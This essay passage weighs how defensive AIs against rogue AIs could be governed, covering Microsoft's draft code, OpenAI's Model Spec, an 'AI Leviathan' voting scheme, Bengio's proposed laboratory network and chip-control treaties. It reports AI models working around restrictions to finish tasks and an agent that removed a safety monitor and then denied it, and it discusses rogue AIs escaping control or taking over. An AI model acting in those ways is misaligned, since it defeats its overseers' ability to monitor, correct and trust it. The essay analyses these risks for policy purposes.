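Developers have so far put human control ahead of speed. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models, intended to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft wants AI to stay firmly under human control rather than act on its own (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*). The company gave recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as a reason not to delay.

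According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If a hostile AI moved to a computer that a defending AI had no permission to enter, a defender that followed this draft would have to stop and report that it had failed. The hostile AI could escape as a result, but the same rule would have prevented most of the harm in the incidents of 2026, when models worked around restrictions to finish their tasks.

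OpenAI gives more detail about who commands its models. Its *Model Spec* (2025) is the public description of how it wants them to behave. In the October 2025 version, root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's other instructions come next, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Most root rules are prohibitions, for instance on breaking the law, and if two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this order of command fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version.

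He also found no change in what OpenAI calls its red lines, which include never letting anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to create cyber weapons. A guardian that watched the world's data centres and broke into the dangerous ones would probably need to do both, so OpenAI's customers could not build one without breaking the company's rules.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight. An unforeseen attack would be one such situation. But according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines people's power to decide for themselves. The model should raise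 its concerns and then leave the decision to people.

A new section requires models to support correction and shutdown, and to report any sign that human oversight has broken down. Another addition forbids a model to get around a restriction by delegating the task, so a defender couldn't ask a less scrupulous AI to hack for it. OpenAI had also explained in March, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), that it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, which is nearly the goal a guardian would need to act without orders.

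These choices make abuse by a customer or by the AI itself less likely, but offer little protection against abuse by the developer. OpenAI writes the root rules and can rewrite them, and a government might force it to. If a model faithfully obeys this chain of command, its safety depends on whoever controls the root rules.

The models also do not reliably follow the rules yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

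### An AI Leviathan

People could give the power to defend them to a group of AIs, so that they don't have to rely on whoever commands a single one. Dan Hendrycks calls such a group an AI Leviathan, after Hobbes, who thought that people could escape a war of all against all only under a power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. The cooperating AIs would combine their strength against any AI that attacked people, took over computers or defected in some other way. As long as no member is stronger than all the others together, each has a reason to keep the rules. Altman hoped that good AIs would combine against a bad one more or less spontaneously, whereas a Leviathan would have settled rules and a joint force.

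It would need a rule for when to act. Suppose it has five members, each of which independently recognises a hostile AI 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless one for hostile 5% of the time.

| Members who must agree | Chance of acting against a hostile AI | Chance of acting against a harmless AI |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.999% | 23% |
| Three | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Five | 59% | 0.00003% |

In a group of five, majority rule catches almost every hostile AI, makes few mistakes and is the hardest rule to abuse. If one member can act alone, an enemy who takes control of one member can launch attacks in the group's name. If all five must agree, the same enemy can block every defence. Under majority rule, the enemy has to take control of three members to do either. These advantages disappear if all five members share the same flaw.

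A Leviathan strong enough to restrain every AI could also overpower everyone else. If three of its five members began to pursue something other than people's safety, nobody outside the group could stop them. The members might also become more alike as they shared data and copied each other's methods, until their votes were no longer independent. The Leviathan would then be a singleton, even though no one had planned it.

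This is hard to avoid by making the Leviathan weaker, because an AI that could resist a weaker Leviathan might also be able to attack people. People could instead keep control of something the Leviathan needs, such as its electricity, and divide the switches among several countries. This would work only until the Leviathan could supply its own power, and would tempt an enemy to seize the switches first.

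### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies that could build and control a group of defending AIs. The laboratories' only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs. Bengio also wanted regulation, but he expected some countries to have weak rules and some organisations to ignore them, so he thought humanity needed the network as a "Plan B".

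The laboratories would be independent nonprofit organisations, funded mostly by governments. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. It would also work with a global body, possibly linked to the United Nations, so that poorer countries had some influence. The laboratories would share their defensive methods, and any discovery that could make AI more capable, only with one another. They would pass safe applications, for instance in medicine, to universities and companies.

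Sharing is meant to protect against a defending AI that goes wrong. If a laboratory far ahead of all the others lost control of its AI, nobody could resist that AI. In Bengio's network, an AI that escaped control would face several good AIs of at least equal ability. The network would also protect people if one of the countries stopped being a democracy, because the others would still have AIs as strong as its own.

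Sharing makes the laboratories' AIs more equal, but also more likely to have the same hidden faults. Bengio wants the laboratories to try different approaches independently and then report their progress, which would make shared faults less likely. For example, they might share their measurements and discoveries but train their models on different data and by different methods.

#### Secrecy

Bengio favours secrecy because attackers could design their AIs to avoid any defence they had read about. He also expects rogue AIs to be based on the latest published research, so unpublished discoveries would keep the defenders ahead. But every laboratory that holds a secret can leak it. If each has an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one is 23% in a network of five laboratories and 40% in a network of ten.

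A rogue AI from inside the network might already know all the network's defensive methods, and secrecy would then fail against the kind of AI that sharing is meant to contain. The laboratories could reduce this danger by keeping some methods off the computers their AIs can reach. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check whether the laboratories are keeping their promises. Outside inspectors with full access could check, but they might also leak the methods.

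#### Speed

Bengio's plan has become harder to carry out since 2023. The most capable AIs now come from companies that keep many of their methods secret, so a network that only stayed ahead of published research could be behind a rogue AI from one of those companies. To catch up, governments would have to pay for roughly as much computing power as the largest laboratories have, or make the companies share their models. A network that relied on the companies' models would not be very independent of them.

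The network might also be slow in a crisis. Computer viruses cross borders, so several governments may have to cooperate to deploy a defence, and the slowest could delay it. Bengio accepts that dictators can act faster but thinks they are more likely to act wrongly, because they tend to trust a single interpretation of events, whereas democracies weigh several. This is a good argument when the decision is whether to build a dangerous AI, because an extra month of debate may prevent a disaster. It is weaker when an attack will be over in a day, unless the governments have agreed beforehand what the laboratories may do.

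#### Capture

Capture happens when an organisation begins to serve some powerful group instead of its mission. Bengio rejects commercial laboratories for this reason. Investors want a growing market share, which discourages a company from sharing discoveries and encourages it to sell AIs that act autonomously, even though AIs that can't are safer. Governments could also capture a laboratory, since they may want military or economic dominance, or power over their opponents at home. Bengio's rules would forbid the laboratories he proposes to use AI for dominance, and governments would agree on the funding together so that none could attach its own conditions.

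OpenAI's history is a reason to be cautious about relying on nonprofit status. Within four years of its founding it created a profit-making arm, because it needed far more money than donors were giving. Public funding would remove that pressure, but each laboratory would still be in a country whose government could send soldiers to its data centre. Bengio also expects the laboratories to work closely with national security agencies when they deploy their defences. Those agencies would have an obvious use for AIs that can disable other people's computers, and China could easily mistake the network for a military alliance.

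Even so, the network is a better way to decide who may command a defending AI than a plan that leaves it to the winner of a race. Anyone who wanted to abuse the AI would need several laboratories under different governments to help, or at least not to notice. But the network has to keep up with richer companies that answer to fewer people.

### Prevention by states

If a defending AI is so hard to govern, it may be better to prevent hostile AIs. Premise 1, however, is that people cannot rely on prevention. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains how demanding prevention might be. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, for beneficial or mixed technologies, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone can make at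 home from common materials.

In such a world, ordinary policing would fail, because among billions of people a few would want to use the bomb. Bostrom argues that safety would require extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Computers would check the recordings and pass them to human officers if something looked suspicious. He presents this as a possible response to a black ball rather than something to build now, and warns that it could make tyranny permanent. Prevention could therefore require as much surveillance as a guardian AI would.

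How much monitoring governments need depends on how many people can build the dangerous technology. A leading AI model still needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, and they all depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Governments could count the chips, license the largest data centres and send inspectors to them, without watching anybody at home.

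This advantage may not last, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If that requirement halves every eight months, an AI that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years, about 1,600 in four years and 24 in eight. Inspectors would have a handful of sites to check at first, but would eventually have to search ordinary offices. Limits on training also have no effect on a model that people have already downloaded. Controlling chips is therefore mainly a way to gain time, perhaps several years, to work on alignment or harden society's defences.

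Chip limits in one country would only move AI development elsewhere, so the limits need a treaty. In comments to a US government advisory committee, Bengio argued that countries should pass laws on AI and agree to international monitoring, since neither computer viruses nor biological ones stop at borders. He suggested offering poorer countries a share of AI's benefits as a reason to sign.

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence of what such a treaty could do. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later nine do. Inspectors could help because making the fuel for a bomb requires large, unusual factories. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop North Korea, which withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world has survived nine nuclear powers partly because each fears retaliation, and a single rogue AI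 might not fear it.

Enforcing a treaty may also require force. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if it broke an international ban. An attack under a treaty would be much more legitimate than one by a company's AI, and more legitimate than the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rivals, though it would look very similar to the data centre's owner.

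Bengio's formula for the risk of catastrophe lets us compare prevention with defence. In the earlier example, a strong defender with bad side effects reduced the risk from 0.1875 to 0.072. Prevention that made superhuman AI harder to build would reduce the risk by the same amount if it lowered PA, the chance that a midsize company can afford a superhuman AI within ten years, from 0.5 to about 0.19. That is a large reduction, but achieving it would not require anyone to trust a superhuman AI.

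Bengio has pointed out that if countries could coordinate perfectly, solving alignment would not be essential, because everyone could agree not to build an AI that might be dangerous. He does not expect such coordination, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Each country would gain most by secretly continuing development while all the others obeyed the agreement. Cheating would become easier as the necessary hardware shrank. The agreement would also have to last indefinitely, through wars and changes of government, since the knowledge of how to build AI would not disappear.

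Even imperfect coordination between countries could make a defending AI easier to govern. Countries that inspected one another's data centres would have a better idea of which systems to suspect and whom to call. They could also agree, before any emergency, who was allowed to disconnect a dangerous system in another country.
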